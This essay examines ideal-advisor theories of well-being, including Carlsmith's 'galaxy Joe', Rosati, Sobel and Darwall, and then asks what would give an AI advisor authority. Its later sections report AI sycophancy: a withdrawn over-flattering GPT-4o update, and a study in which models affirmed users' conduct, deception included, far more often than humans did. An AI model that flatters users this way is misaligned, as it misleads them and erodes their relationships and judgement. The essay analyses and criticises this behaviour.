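The tactless woman at least understands what her ideal self wants her to do. Joe Carlsmith's 2021 essay *On the limits of idealized values* describes an ideal self whose wants the actual person could not understand. Carlsmith thinks philosophers talk about full information too casually, as though an ordinary human could have it after a few improvements, when a being who had it would be more like a god. As an example, he imagines galaxy Joe, a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy.

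Galaxy Joe shows the actual Joe his ideal world, where patterns of light bounce between tiny mirror-like machines that compute something no human concept describes. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz. When Joe asks whether it is conscious, Galaxy Joe thinks the closest short answer is no. Joe can create either this world or a world of happy puppies playing in the grass. He can see for himself what is good about the puppies, but Galaxy Joe gravely tells him that choosing them would be a ridiculous mistake.

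By hypothesis, Joe would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the process that produced him. Galaxy Joe may have found something precious that Joe can't see, or the process may have turned him into an alien who started out as Joe. Carlsmith doubts that there is a fact about which of these happened. The value-making theory he is discussing leaves no independent truth that could show the process had gone wrong.

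In one of his examples, a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. After reading it, he would say that it had opened his eyes, but for now the change looks to him like brainwashing. An accurate forecast of his reaction doesn't help him decide which description is right, because he already accepts that he would change his mind.

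Carlsmith considers one test for telling persuasion from mind control, which is whether the method would have worked equally well for any message. If so, its success is a poor reason to believe the message it was used for. An orator who could convince Joe of anything fails this test. But so do many attachments that people are happy to have, since someone who loves her home town would have loved a different one if she had grown up there. The novel passes because it works only through its content.

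The ideal self's approval of the process that produced it does not show that the process was sound either. As Carlsmith puts it, "Self-ratification is too cheap." If the novel has made a reader an egoist, he will approve of having read it, because it led him to what he now thinks is worth pursuing. A skilled brainwasher could likewise make his victims approve of having been brainwashed.

Galaxy Joe is a greater threat to theories of value in general than to a theory of personal good, because in the story he says which world he thinks is better. An advisor of Railton's kind would instead have to consider what he would want for himself if he were about to become Joe again, with a human brain and no way of enjoying the patterns of light. He might well want Joe to have the puppies. But, like the empathetic self, he would reach that view from his own priorities, and Joe could not tell whether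 they were sensible.

Carlsmith also asks whether someone considering putting down her dog should consult a version of the dog with a galaxy-sized brain. Hardly anyone would think so, and he asks what makes humans different. One difference is that people often want to understand their situation better, so a better-informed self partly fulfils a wish they already have. This supports listening to a self who has improved in ways the person hoped for, but it gives less support to listening to galaxy Joe, because a man can wish to understand his own life better without wishing to become something he can't understand.

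It also fits how Carlsmith's own trust varies. He sometimes imagines a ghost version of himself who can travel anywhere in space and time, watch how his actions affect other people, and replay events with changes. The ghost is not much smarter than he is and can't understand anything he couldn't. He trusts it a great deal, partly because it is so ordinary. But when he imagines the ghost copying itself, altering its mind and building a civilization, his confidence fades as the ghosts become stranger.

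A commenter on the essay suggested idealizing in small steps, with each improved self approving the next. Carlsmith agrees that this is a reasonable rule of thumb. But even if every step looks safe to the person taking it, Joe may have little reason to trust the final self. Similarly, a man may trust his sister, who trusts her accountant, who trusts a cousin, and still be unwise to trust the cousin with his savings.

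### Caring under ordinary good conditions

To judge whether something is good for a person, Rosati asks whether he would care about it under "ordinary optimal conditions", which Norlin explains as being free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. She does not require that he care about it now. That would be too strict, since a man in a deep depression may care about nothing, and plenty of things are still good for him.

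In later work, Rosati applied the same test to the idealization itself and called the result two-tier internalism. On this view, something can be good for a person only if, under suitably improved conditions, she would care about it for her actual self. Those conditions are suitable only if, in an ordinary good state, she would care about what she would want under them.

Full-information theorists can respond that calm, sensible people do care about what they would want with full information, so full information meets the test. Railton makes a similar psychological claim, that people convinced of such a fact would feel its force. The tactless woman shows how unreliable this can be, because her interest may depend on how fully her ideal self is described. Suppose someone tells her, when she is calm, that if she knew everything, she would want herself to be more tactful. She might well be interested.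 But she may lose interest again if he explains that knowing everything includes feeling her friends' embarrassment as if it were her own.

Norlin says that whether real people would care about their ideal advisor's wishes is an empirical question, and he does not pursue it. But evidence about what most people care about would not be enough to defend the theory, because a definition of personal good has to hold for everyone. Rosati needs only one person who, in a perfectly good state, would not care about their ideal advisor's wishes.

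Sarch (2010) challenges the first premise. He regards Rosati's defence of internalism as the most comprehensive available, but argues that none of her five arguments for it succeeds and that two-tier internalism has problems of its own. If he is right, Rosati's objection loses its first premise, but this does little to help full-information theorists. If a thing can be good for someone who could never care about it, we have much less reason to define her good by what any version of her would want. An objective theorist could say that friendship is simply good for the tactless woman.

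### Bringing the ideal self closer

Norlin's main reply is that Rosati's argument applies only when the ideal self knows all there is to know about her options. He compares theories of this kind with a standard account of colour, on which something is yellow if it would look yellow to a certain kind of person under certain conditions. For a theory of personal good, the natural choice is the person herself, in conditions that include being well informed. This approach does not require her to be omniscient. Norlin thinks Rosati might accept the theory if "full information" meant everything the person was capable of knowing.

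Such a theory gives the tactless woman sensible advice. She may be unable to share her friends' feelings, but she can learn that two of them have stopped calling because of her remarks. If she likes having them around, her better-informed self will want her to be careful about what she says, and she can understand why. The theory also excludes Galaxy Joe, since no human being could know what he knows.

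The word "capable" is vague. Perhaps the woman couldn't feel empathy this week but could after three years of therapy. If her ideal self has been through the therapy, the actual woman may again not care what that self wants. If her ideal self hasn't, the theory ignores something she could learn that might greatly affect how her life goes. The restriction also leaves out facts that a person can't learn. A man with severe memory loss may no longer be able to take in that a new medicine makes him ill, but the medicine is still bad for him.

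Norlin suspects that people exaggerate the gap between full and limited information because they associate full information with a viewpoint from which things look the same to everyone. He points out that a theorist can combine full information with a good that varies from person to person. Railton does this, so Lonnie-Plus's advice is specific to Lonnie. But tailoring advice to a person does not make it intelligible to them. Even if Galaxy Joe's ideal world appealed to no other galaxy-sized mind, it would baffle Joe just as much.

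Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, tries to show that a person has reason to listen to an ideal self who differs from her. He takes Rosati to argue that full-information theories cannot properly handle questions about what kind of person to be, because they identify a person with her current motives, and she may hold ideals that conflict with those motives. Beaulieu responds by counting her ideals among her motives. Rosati agrees that ideals matter, and in *Featured Philosop-her* describes each person's "self-ideal", a conception of what sort of person she is and what her life is about, which she usually lives up to imperfectly.

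Beaulieu's proposal works well if the tactless woman wishes she were kinder. Her empathetic self is then close to the person she wants to be, so she has her own reason to take that self seriously, even though tact doesn't appeal to her at the moment. But if she prides herself on her frankness and thinks of tact as polite lying, counting her ideal of frankness among her motives makes the empathetic self more alien to her than before.

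Beaulieu also argues that the changes involved in becoming fully informed benefit a person. Many of them surely do, but this claim needs a standard of benefit. If the standard is what the fully informed self would want, the claim proves very little, since she is likely to approve of whatever made her what she is. If the standard is what the actual person cares about now, the frank woman's new empathy may not count as a benefit. The standard could also be some independent fact about what is good for people, but a theorist who appeals to that is no longer explaining a person's good by what her ideal self would want.

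Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, defends a simple desire theory that doesn't use an ideal self. He thinks that neither the desires people have because of false beliefs nor the desires they lack because they are missing true ones justify replacing it with an informed desire theory. He argues that the simple theory has a principled way of dealing with desires that depend on false beliefs, and that the mere fact that a false belief caused a desire is no reason to discount what fulfilling it adds to someone's life.

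Murphy's theory avoids Rosati's objection because it doesn't depend on a stranger's wants. It also keeps much of the ideal self's good advice. If the tactless woman wants to keep her friends, tact is useful to her whether or not she feels for them. But she may have no desire that tact would serve. Perhaps she has never had a close friend, doesn't know what she is missing, and doesn't want one. The theory then seems to imply that friendship would do nothing for her unless she came to want it. Many people would find that harder to accept than the idea that she should sometimes listen to a self who is rather unlike her.

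These replies all bring the standard for a person's good closer to her actual self, and so lose some of the guidance an ideal self could have given her. An advisor whose authority did not depend on being her might avoid this tradeoff.

### An advisor that was never her

An AI advisor is alien from the start, since it has never been homesick in a foreign country or lost a friend through rudeness. But nobody claims that a person should listen to it because it is a version of her, so Rosati's premises apply to it differently.

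Her first premise limits what can be good for a person, and therefore what any advisor can correctly recommend for that person's good. Suppose an AI tells the tactless woman that a life of silent contemplation would be good for her. If internalism is true, the AI is wrong unless she could come to care about such a life under ordinary good conditions. This gives us a way to check the recommendation, but no reason to distrust the AI. The premise also applies only to her own good. If the AI tells her that humiliating people is wrong, her indifference does not refute the claim, any more than the Knave's indifference makes his cheating just.

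The second premise is much weaker when applied to an AI advisor. The ideal self had to feel the friends' discomfort because her responses determined what was good for the actual woman. An AI that only reports what is good has to understand the friends' discomfort correctly, which it can do without sharing it. It might learn from their messages which remarks they resented, much as a doctor who has never been pregnant can tell that a pregnancy is going badly. But perhaps some facts about feelings are available only to those who have had them. A system without feelings would then miss those facts, and at least some of its predictions would probably be wrong.

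The third premise raises a less obvious problem. A theory of personal good gives no role to an AI's own preferences, if it has any, but an AI that works out what an idealized version of its user would want may end up modelling galaxy Joe. Even if it did this flawlessly, the user would receive advice based on concerns that he doesn't share and can't understand. So the more a designer idealizes the user, the more strongly Rosati's objection applies. It applies only weakly to Lang's advisor, because its user describes the self she hopes to become. It applies more strongly to CEV, which extrapolates people much further, although Carlsmith notes that Yudkowsky's formula includes what people would want if they were more like the people they wish they were.

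### What else could give an AI authority

People trust weather forecasters because they are usually right, without caring whether the forecasters resemble them. An AI could earn trust in the same way. Suppose that for a year the tactless woman shows an AI her messages before sending them, but ignores its warnings. Of the 50 messages it warned her about, 45 caused offence, and hardly any of the messages it didn't warn her about did. She now has an excellent reason to believe its next warning, although she still can't feel why the message would offend. Rosati's argument gives her no reason to doubt the warning, because she wants to know how people will react, and the AI has predicted that accurately.

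This record, like the Knave's years of good advice about jobs and restaurants, has no bearing on moral questions, such as whether she should mind hurting people. It also doesn't cover ways of life that nobody has tried, of which galaxy Joe's world of mirrors would be an extreme example.

An AI doesn't need a track record if it gives reasons that the person can check. It might point out that one friend stopped replying the day after she made a joke about his divorce, and suggest that she ask him about it. She doesn't have to trust the AI, because the messages are on her own phone. A stranger could have made the same observation with the same effect. Shemmer holds that advice must be justifiable to the listener or to someone the listener has reason to trust. On this view, Galaxy Joe may have no advice to give, because he admits that he can't explain the appeal of his world to Joe as he is.

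Reasons of this sort can persuade her only if she understands them and they bear on something she cares about. They can also convince her without being good reasons, particularly if the AI argues much better than she does. She could test for this by asking a second copy of the AI to argue for the opposite advice, which nobody can do with a hypothetical self. If she found both cases equally convincing, she would know that her conviction owed more to the AI's skill than to the facts. If she found the second case weak, that would be only some evidence for the original advice. The egoist novel might pass the same test, since its readers might be unmoved by an equally skilful novel in praise of altruism.

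In cases like Lonnie's, where advice does not change what the person wants, we can also judge it by whether the person is later glad to have taken it. Lonnie wanted a settled stomach before he drank the clear fluids, and afterwards he can tell whether he has one.

Later approval is much weaker evidence when the advice has changed the person who approves, as with the man whose advisor kept telling him he would love opera. Suppose the AI tells the tactless woman that her friends are too sensitive for her, and that she would be happier living mostly alone with a job where frankness is useful. Five years later she is a restaurant critic, sees almost nobody and is delighted with her life. This life may suit her, or five years without friends may have removed her wish for any, and she would be equally pleased in either case. Carlsmith gives a more extreme example, in which people who spend time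 in bliss-inducing machines regularly come to regard time in the machines as the highest good.

Approval is evidence that advice was good only to the extent that bad advice would probably not have been approved. An AI might tell 100 women like her to live alone, and another 100 to learn tact and keep their friends. If 90 in each group are glad afterwards, their gladness does not show which advice was better. It would be more informative if 90 were glad in one group and 40 in the other, but one way of life might just be better at making people content with it, as the machines are.

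The AI could make her later approval more informative by telling her in advance how it expects the advice to change her, so that she could object while she still has her present concerns. She might be mistaken in agreeing, because she doesn't yet know what it is like to live alone, but the new life cannot have produced her agreement. If the AI accurately described what she would become, she agreed without the AI wearing her down, and she was glad afterwards, her agreement and gladness together would support the advice much better than her gladness alone.

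The earlier and later judgements sometimes conflict. The altruist objects now to what the novel would do to him, but he would be grateful for it later. Carlsmith thinks that nothing about a person's hypothetical selves forces that person to side with either judgement. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject such a self, however ideal the process that produced it had seemed. On this view, idealized selves are only candidate advisors, and the actual person has to choose which of them to listen to. An AI would be another candidate, and even if it told the altruist exactly what is in the novel and what has become of its other readers, he would still have to decide whether to read it.

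## The objection that the ideal self need not care about the actual self

Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of the traveller who craved milk, knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, but he need not care. Someone with all his knowledge and powers of reasoning could watch Lonnie drink the milk with only mild curiosity. Rosati asked whether the actual person would care what her ideal self wants. Other critics ask whether her ideal self would care about her. These are separate questions, because one person can care what another wants without the other caring about them.

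Donald Hubin raised this kind of worry in his 1996 article "Hypothetical Motivation", and Richard Arneson later adopted it. In Shemmer's example, John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. John is thinking about the path, so his wish does not show what is good for the neighbour. An ideal self also has different goals from the actual self, so what he wants for the actual self may reflect only his own concerns. Suppose he wants a life of leisure for himself and a life of hard work for the actual self. Shemmer thinks we should conclude that he perversely wants the actual self to suffer, not that hard work is good for the actual self.

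Defenders of the theory are therefore relying on an unstated hope that, as Shemmer puts it, "a person will have some good will towards his hypothetical counterpart".

### Indifference

Most people care about the self whose toothache they will have, but few worry about how a version of themselves who took a different job is doing. Lonnie is this second kind of self to Lonnie-Plus, his idealized version, who will never feel Lonnie's stomach ache. Ordinary self-concern therefore explains why people hope the ideal self would care about the actual self, but it gives little support for that hope.

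Railton's wording suggests one way to give the ideal advisor a stake, which is to have him choose as if he were about to become Lonnie. He would then have the same reason to avoid the milk as anyone who expects to suffer for a mistake. His advice would depend on ordinary prudence rather than kindness, which is probably enough in Lonnie's case.

Information and good reasoning don't guarantee prudence. Many well-informed smokers don't much care what happens to them at seventy. In *Welfare and Rational Care*, Darwall (2002) describes a depressed man who prefers isolation and sleep. The man knows he might enjoy an evening with friends and agrees that going out would be better for him, but he asks why that matters. A man who loathes himself may go further and treat the fact that something would benefit him as a reason not to do it. Darwall thinks both men are mistaken about their reasons, but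 neither contradicts himself, and both may know what they would enjoy.

Full information might cure some people of self-hatred, particularly those who hate themselves for something they didn't do, but there is little reason to think it would cure everyone. If the depressed man's ideal self kept this low opinion of himself, and so wanted the actual man to want only sleep, Railton's formula would imply that sleep was best for him. A theorist could sensibly require that the ideal self not be depressed, but this adds a condition beyond information and rationality, and the obvious reason for adding it is that depressed people often neglect their own good.

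An ideal self who does not care about the actual self could also have whims about how the actual self should live. Without making any error of fact or logic, Lonnie-Plus could want Lonnie's life to be amusing to watch, or want Lonnie to become as much like him as possible.

### Better off dead

In 1994 Sobel described a worse possibility, that the ideal self might think the actual self would be better off dead. The ideal self has had understanding and experiences that the actual self never will, and might find the actual self terribly limited by comparison. Most of the objections in Sobel's article concern whether any one judge could compare all the lives open to a person, but this one would remain even if a judge could.

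Sobel worries that an ideal self would judge the lives of ordinary people the way a healthy person judges life with severe brain damage. The healthy person may say that she would rather die, because she is picturing everything she would lose, but someone who lives with such damage may enjoy most of her days. The healthy person's horror is evidence of how much the two lives differ, but not much evidence of how good the second one is. Sobel can accept that death is sometimes best for someone, but it is not best for a woman with a decent job, two friends and a garden. Yet on a value-making theory, if her ideal self wants her dead, then death is good for her.

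Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who summarizes Sobel's article in *Against utilitarianism*, counts this among its weaker arguments. He says it is obviously anthropomorphic to suggest that an ideal judge would despise us and wish us dead. That seems fair if the judge is a machine, since nobody has to build a machine that feels superior. But it is a poor defence of Railton, whose judge is supposed to be a version of the person, with reactions that are meant to count because they are in some sense the person's own. If the theorist says that the ideal self is too unlike a human being to feel contempt, Rosati will ask why an actual person should listen to her.

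Yudkowsky's more interesting reply starts from psychologists' findings that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current situation, and that a loss typically hurts about twice as much as an equal gain pleases. Such judgements are inconsistent, because the same outcome can count as a gain from one starting point and a loss from another. To give coherent advice, a model of a human being has to convert them into judgements about the outcomes themselves. An ideal self who had done this would no longer see an ordinary life as a huge loss compared with her own. If she also had an accurate picture of the actual person, she would see that a small improvement in that person's life would feel to them like a large and joyful gain.

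Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose that a life no better than not existing scores 0, the woman with the garden scores 60, and her ideal self scores 1,000. From 1,000, the ordinary life is a loss of 940 and death is a loss of 1,000. If losses count double, these become 1,880 and 2,000, so the ideal self should still prefer the ordinary life. She would prefer death only if she measured the ordinary life against her own but failed to measure death the same way. People often make this mistake when they say they would rather die than go blind, but a being who makes no errors of reasoning presumably wouldn't.

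However, the ideal self might not be making an error. She might hold the settled view that a life without a certain degree of understanding is degrading and worse than not living at all. Some people hold views of this kind about lives only slightly worse than their own. Full information doesn't rule this view out, because she already knows exactly how much the woman enjoys her garden and thinks that enjoying it is part of what is degrading. A theorist who wants to call this a prejudice can't appeal to an independent fact about the worth of the woman's life if the ideal self's wants are what make things good for her.

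Another reply is that the ideal self would want to improve the actual self's condition rather than have her die. Someone who thinks her sister's flat is squalid normally wants her sister to move. On this view, Sobel confuses contempt for a condition with contempt for the person in it. If some process could turn the actual self into the ideal self, the ideal self would naturally advise her to go through it.

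The distinction is a good one, but the reply has two problems. First, there is usually no process that would turn the actual self into the ideal one. Lonnie can't become all-knowing, and a theory of his good has to rank the things he can actually have. Even a machine with a flawless model of Lonnie-Plus would not necessarily know how to turn Lonnie into him. So the ideal self still has to say what she wants for the actual self if the actual self stays roughly as she is, which is Sobel's question. Second, the reply assumes that the ideal self is fond of the actual self, as people generally are of their sisters. Without that fondness, the ideal self may be like a passer-by who is disgusted by the flat, has no interest in the tenant, and simply wants the building pulled down.

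### Caring about other things

An ideal self can be warm, generous and free of contempt and still give advice that isn't good for the person who gets it, because she may care about other things as well. Lonnie-Plus might want Lonnie to give his last bottle of water to a sicker man. Philosophers usually discuss such cases as a problem about self-sacrifice. Heathwood sets the argument out in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* (2011), and it runs roughly like this:

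1. If someone acts voluntarily, she does what she most wants to do.
2. If she is also fully informed, then according to the standard desire theories, what she most wants is what is best for her.
3. An act is a self-sacrifice only if it is not in the agent's best interest.
4. So nobody can knowingly and voluntarily sacrifice herself.

He writes that if the standard theories are right, "we can't help but be egoists". The argument applies to any theory that counts all of a person's desires, including those she would have if idealized.

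Suppose a woman gives a kidney to a stranger. She knows the risks, and her ideal self, who knows them better, wants her to want to do it. The ideal advisor theory then implies that losing the kidney was good for her, even though she thought she was giving something up.

Heathwood himself believes that the right kind of simple actual-desire theory can answer the argument. For instance, a theory that adds up satisfied and frustrated desires over a whole life can count the pain, the weeks off work and the abandoned marathon against her wish to help. An ideal advisor theory has more trouble doing this because it uses a single verdict about what the ideal self would want her actual self to want, and the ideal self has already weighed the stranger's life against the marathon in reaching that verdict.

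The theorist could try to exclude some of the ideal self's concerns. Sobel reads Mill's test of competent judges as concerning what a person would prefer "independent of moral considerations". That would handle the kidney case if the woman donated from a sense of duty. It wouldn't help if she donated because she loves her brother, or spent her savings on restoring a chapel because she thought it beautiful, since neither motive need be moral. Much of what people care about does little for them. Darwall mentions the things he tries to provide for his children, some of which will bear fruit only decades after his death, when he can no longer benefit much from anything. He sees no reason to expect that how much a person values something will match how much good it does her.

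Shemmer describes an ideal self who undergoes a religious conversion. The information he has makes the conversion reasonable but doesn't require it, so another equally well-informed person might not have converted. He now thinks it desirable that his actual self convert too, but it would be unreasonable for the actual self to do so, even if he knew of this wish. The ideal self's concern involves no malice and no sacrifice in any ordinary sense, and he may sincerely believe that he is doing his actual self a kindness. But his wish comes from his new faith, so it is a poor guide to what is good for a man who doesn't share that faith.

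### Adding benevolence

The obvious repair is to require that Lonnie-Plus be benevolent towards Lonnie as well as fully informed and rational. He would then care about Lonnie's stomach ache and would not want Lonnie dead. If we asked him to advise only out of concern for Lonnie, he would leave the other traveller's thirst out of his advice.

Shemmer points out that this makes the theory circular. To be benevolent towards someone is to intend to promote his well-being, and well-being is what the theory was supposed to explain. The repaired theory would say:

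- Something is good for Lonnie if and only if Lonnie-Plus, who wants what is good for Lonnie, would want Lonnie to want it.

This may well be true, but a person who didn't already understand the phrase "good for Lonnie" would learn nothing from it. It is like defining a funny joke as one that makes people with a good sense of humour laugh, and then defining a good sense of humour as a tendency to laugh at funny jokes.

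Making Lonnie-Plus benevolent also turns his verdict into a report, because he is then trying to find out what is already good for Lonnie.

A theorist might try to define goodwill without mentioning anyone's good, perhaps by saying that a benevolent advisor wants the actual self's own desires satisfied. That avoids the circularity, but then the actual self's desires determine what is good for him, and the ideal self is only a very capable assistant in satisfying them. Shemmer considers another suggestion, that the ideal self should start with what he wants for himself and remove whatever the actual self wouldn't enjoy. That would handle Griffin's caviar example, but it relies on enjoyment, a notion a desire theorist isn't entitled to use here. A theorist who is willing to treat pleasure as something we can recognize independently might as well say that pleasure is what's good for people and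 drop the advisor from the theory.

Shemmer therefore replaces benevolence with respect for autonomy, which is the basis of his rule that advice must be justifiable to the listener or to someone the listener trusts. If the advice would reduce the actual self's autonomy, the ideal self must be able to justify that as well. This stops the ideal self from using the actual self as a toy, because the actual self could not accept "it would amuse me" as a justification.

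A requirement that advice be justifiable still isn't quite enough. It picks out the advice a person has reason to accept, but people have reason to accept many things that aren't for their benefit. John may be able to justify his wish that his neighbour clean the path by pointing out that he has cleaned it himself for the last six months. The neighbour would then have a good reason to clean it, even though doing so wouldn't benefit him.

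### Starting from care

Darwall proposes defining a person's good by reference to care, rather than defining care as wanting her good. On this view, which he calls a rational care theory of welfare, something is good for a person if it is what one should want for her insofar as one cares about her.

The theory depends on a distinction between caring for someone and merely wanting her to do well. John Stuart Mill observed that people who want money for what it buys can come to want it for itself, because they associate it with other things they want. Darwall thinks someone could come to want a stranger's good in the same way, or on a whim. Suppose a man hears a violinist's name on the radio and, on a whim, wants her to prosper. If she falls ill, he will be disappointed, as he would be if a horse he had picked came last. Someone who cared about her would be sad for her and want her to recover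 for her sake, whereas the man with the whim only wants a certain outcome.

If the theory has to define care, it seems to become circular again, since caring for someone appears to consist in being responsive to her good. Darwall answers that he doesn't need a definition, because sympathetic concern is a real psychological state that we can pick out and study, just as people could pick out water long before they knew what it was made of. His evidence is how we explain people's attitudes. We say that a woman wants her friend to do well because she cares about him, but never that she cares about him because she wants him to do well. If caring were nothing more than that want, the first explanation would be empty.

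Darwall also considers an objection based on an analogy with belief. A belief ought to be true, but it would be odd to define truth as whatever we ought to believe. Truth comes first, and beliefs should conform to it. One might think that welfare comes first in the same way, and that care should be guided by it. Darwall replies with the example of a novelist who happily believes that his book has sold 10,000 copies when it has sold 12. Two people who care about him might agree on all the facts, including how happy the belief makes him, and still disagree about whether the belief is good for him. Darwall can't see what they would be disagreeing about except what to want for him. By contrast, two people who agree that the book sold 12 copies can't disagree about whether it is true that it did.

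The theory handles the earlier cases well. An indifferent ideal self can't settle what is good for anyone. The self-loather's good is what someone who cared about him would want for him, even though he doesn't want it for himself. Darwall distinguishes empathy from sympathy. Empathizing with a deeply depressed woman means imagining how worthless she feels, while sympathizing with her means that she matters to you and that you see her situation as that of someone who matters. Sobel's contemptuous ideal self has full empathy but no sympathy. The kidney donor can make a real sacrifice, because someone who thought only of her might want her to keep her kidney, while she cares about other people too.

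A drawback of Darwall's view is that it leaves the ideal self with no role. He defines a person's good as what someone who cares about her should want for her. It doesn't matter whether that someone is a version of her, a parent or a stranger, so identity no longer gives anyone special authority. The definition also depends on what one *should* want, whereas Railton had hoped to explain a person's good by facts about what someone *would* want. And it leaves many practical questions unanswered. Two parents who both love their daughter may disagree about whether she should go to law school, and being told to want whatever a loving parent should want won't help them.

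Darwall's theory may also face counterexamples. A father might want his son, for the son's own sake, to own up to a theft, even though the son will lose his job and his friends. Darwall could say that owning up would be good for the son, since he defends the view that the best life for a person consists largely in activities through which she appreciates things of real worth, including other people. Many parents would agree. But if everything admirable that a loving person wants for someone turns out to benefit him, the theory will again fail to count some real sacrifices as sacrifices. So Darwall escapes the circle, but only by giving up the ideal advisor theory, and whether his own theory separates welfare from virtue clearly enough is open to doubt.

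He also thinks care isn't the only thing people owe each other. When a toddler refuses broccoli, the refusal matters to a caring parent only as a sign that eating it would upset him. When the child grows up, his refusals matter in themselves, even when he refuses something that would be good for him. A parent who still considered only what was good for him would be treating him as a toddler. Adults want care from some people and respect from nearly everyone, and a good advisor has to provide both.

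### An advisor with no stake in the user

An AI advisor isn't a version of its user, so she can't even hope that self-interest will make it kind to her. If it behaves as though it cares about her, someone trained it to. Its makers also have their own wishes. A company that wants people to use its product every day is in John's position, since daily use may or may not benefit the user.

On the other hand, the designer of an AI advisor can instruct it to "want what is good for the user" without circularity, because she isn't trying to define anyone's good. The instruction is unspecific, though, so she still has to decide how the system should find out what is good for a particular person.

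Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) propose a research programme on this problem in *Positive Alignment*. They work at universities and at companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that most work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human intentions and goals, has aimed at preventing harm. In their view, a system can satisfy a growing list of prohibitions without benefiting its users. They compare this focus on harm with twentieth-century psychology, in which researchers learned a great deal about mental illness but much less about living well. They want systems that actively support flourishing, which researchers currently take to include health, satisfaction with life, a sense of purpose, good character and close relationships.

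They suggest that a system with such a target might also avoid faults like sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Developers now have to deal with such faults one at a time, sometimes after they have done damage. Laukkonen and colleagues offer this idea only as a possibility, based on an analogy with psychology, where work on people's strengths has sometimes reduced psychiatric symptoms. It is not yet known whether anything similar happens with language models.

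They recognize that a system that promotes flourishing could interfere too much in people's lives, and they answer that users and communities should decide what it aims at. They call it "consented guidance" when a user authorizes the system to help bring her immediate actions into line with her higher goals, and "technocratic imposition" when a company chooses the goals for her.

In Darwall's terms this is closer to respect than to care, and his example of a depressed man shows where the two conflict. Suppose the man asks an AI to write to his friends and cancel their plans for the evening. If it asks about his higher goals, he may sincerely say that he wants people to leave him alone. A system that took its goals entirely from him would write a tactful message, while a friend who cared about him would probably suggest that he go for an hour. Laukkonen and colleagues also reject satisfying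 every preference, however inappropriate, so they presumably wouldn't want the system to just write the message. But if it presses him to go, it is acting on a view of his good that he hasn't authorized. The difficulty would be much smaller if he had agreed, when he felt better, that it should push him when he was low, but most people don't make such arrangements.

Companies have begun to publish documents on how their systems should treat users. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, in its 2025 versions, tells the assistant to help people and not to flatter them. The assistant may sympathize with a user's opinion, but it should not change its own position just to agree with her. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, also asks Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as to what she wants at the moment, without imposing its own idea of what is good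 for her. The constitution accepts reliance on Claude if the user would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so Claude can simply write it, but it should handle the request differently if she has said she wants to improve.

The test of what a user would endorse on reflection appeals to a less idealized version of the ideal self. This reflective user has only stopped to think, and knows nothing that the actual user couldn't learn. She is therefore unlikely to despise anyone, or to want the stranger fed without noticing what the user would lose. But she also shares the actual user's blind spots, so a self-loathing user might reflect for a week and still endorse every harmful thing he had asked for. It therefore seems right that Anthropic combines the test with an instruction to care about the user's long-term good, although nobody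 has shown how to weigh the two when they conflict.

Both documents leave a practical risk in cases like the kidney donation. An AI might tell a woman that donating would be a wonderful thing to do, and she might take this to mean that she will be better off. An advisor who cares about both her and strangers with kidney disease ought to tell her whether it is talking about her good or theirs.

### Flattery and its effects

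Published instructions describe how developers intend a model to behave, but training can work against that intent. Developers train many models partly by having people compare answers and rewarding the model for the kind they prefer. As Laukkonen and colleagues note, such preferences need not match any fuller idea of flourishing. People often like to hear that they are right. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model then widely used in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the update had made the model excessively flattering. The company attributed this to giving too much weight to short-term feedback from users.

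Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how common such flattery is and how it affects people. They first compared the responses of 11 leading models with those of humans to questions in which users described something they had done. The models affirmed the users' actions 50% more often than people did, so if people approved in 40 cases out of 100, the models would approve in 60. The models did this even when the user mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone.

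The researchers then ran two preregistered experiments with a total of 1,604 participants. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

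Some of these people were probably in the right, and some relationships aren't worth repairing, so we can't conclude that the sycophantic model harmed all of them. Cheng and colleagues also measured what people said they were willing to do, not what they later did. The models they tested are from 2025, and developers have been trying to reduce sycophancy since then. But the finding about ratings is mainly about people, so it is less likely to become outdated. If users prefer the advisor that makes them more stubborn, a company that trains its models to please them will tend to produce that advisor, whatever instructions it publishes.

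The result also bears on how to tell whether an AI is looking after its users. Asking them straight away doesn't work well, because the flattered participants were more satisfied. A fairer test of what they would endorse on reflection might be to go back after a few weeks, show each participant the other person's account of the quarrel, and ask what advice she now wishes she had received. Her answer would still not settle what was good for her, but it would be much closer to the standard in Anthropic's document than a rating given in the first five minutes.

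Training a model to disagree more would not help either. The tactless woman tells her friends about their faults all day without caring how they feel, and an AI that found fault with every plan would be no more useful than one that praised everything. A model's agreement should depend on the facts. If it tells one man he was right to leave a violent business partner and another that he was wrong to read his wife's letters, it may please the first and annoy the second while helping both.

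### Whether care has to be felt

One might grant all this and still think something is missing if the advisor feels nothing. In *With Friends Like These*, Lott and Hasselberger (2025) discuss this question in the case of friendship. They take friends to be people who care about each other for the other's own sake, know and welcome this, and share part of their lives. Companies already advertise chatbots in these terms. Replika, which its makers call a companion "who cares", has an estimated 25 million users, one of whom says he loves his Replika as if she were human.

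Lott and Hasselberger accept the usual objection that the software, which has no pulse or tears, doesn't love anyone back. When it answers a sad message with comforting words, it has classified patterns in the text, and Sherry Turkle, a critic of such companions, calls the result "pretend empathy". But their main argument is that a user who understands what the program is can't sensibly be its friend. Being a friend to something requires caring about its good for its own sake, and they argue that an AI agent has no good of its own. An animal can live well or badly whatever anyone else needs from it, while a program can only work well or badly for the people who use it.

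Others are less worried about one-sided relationships with robots. The roboticist Kate Darling compares them to people's relationships with pets, and points out that we can care about things that can't care back. The bioethicist Nancy Jecker accepts that robots don't like us but thinks that one-sided affection can still count as a kind of friendship. Both defend the user's feelings for the robot, but they give her no reason to think that it cares about her interests.

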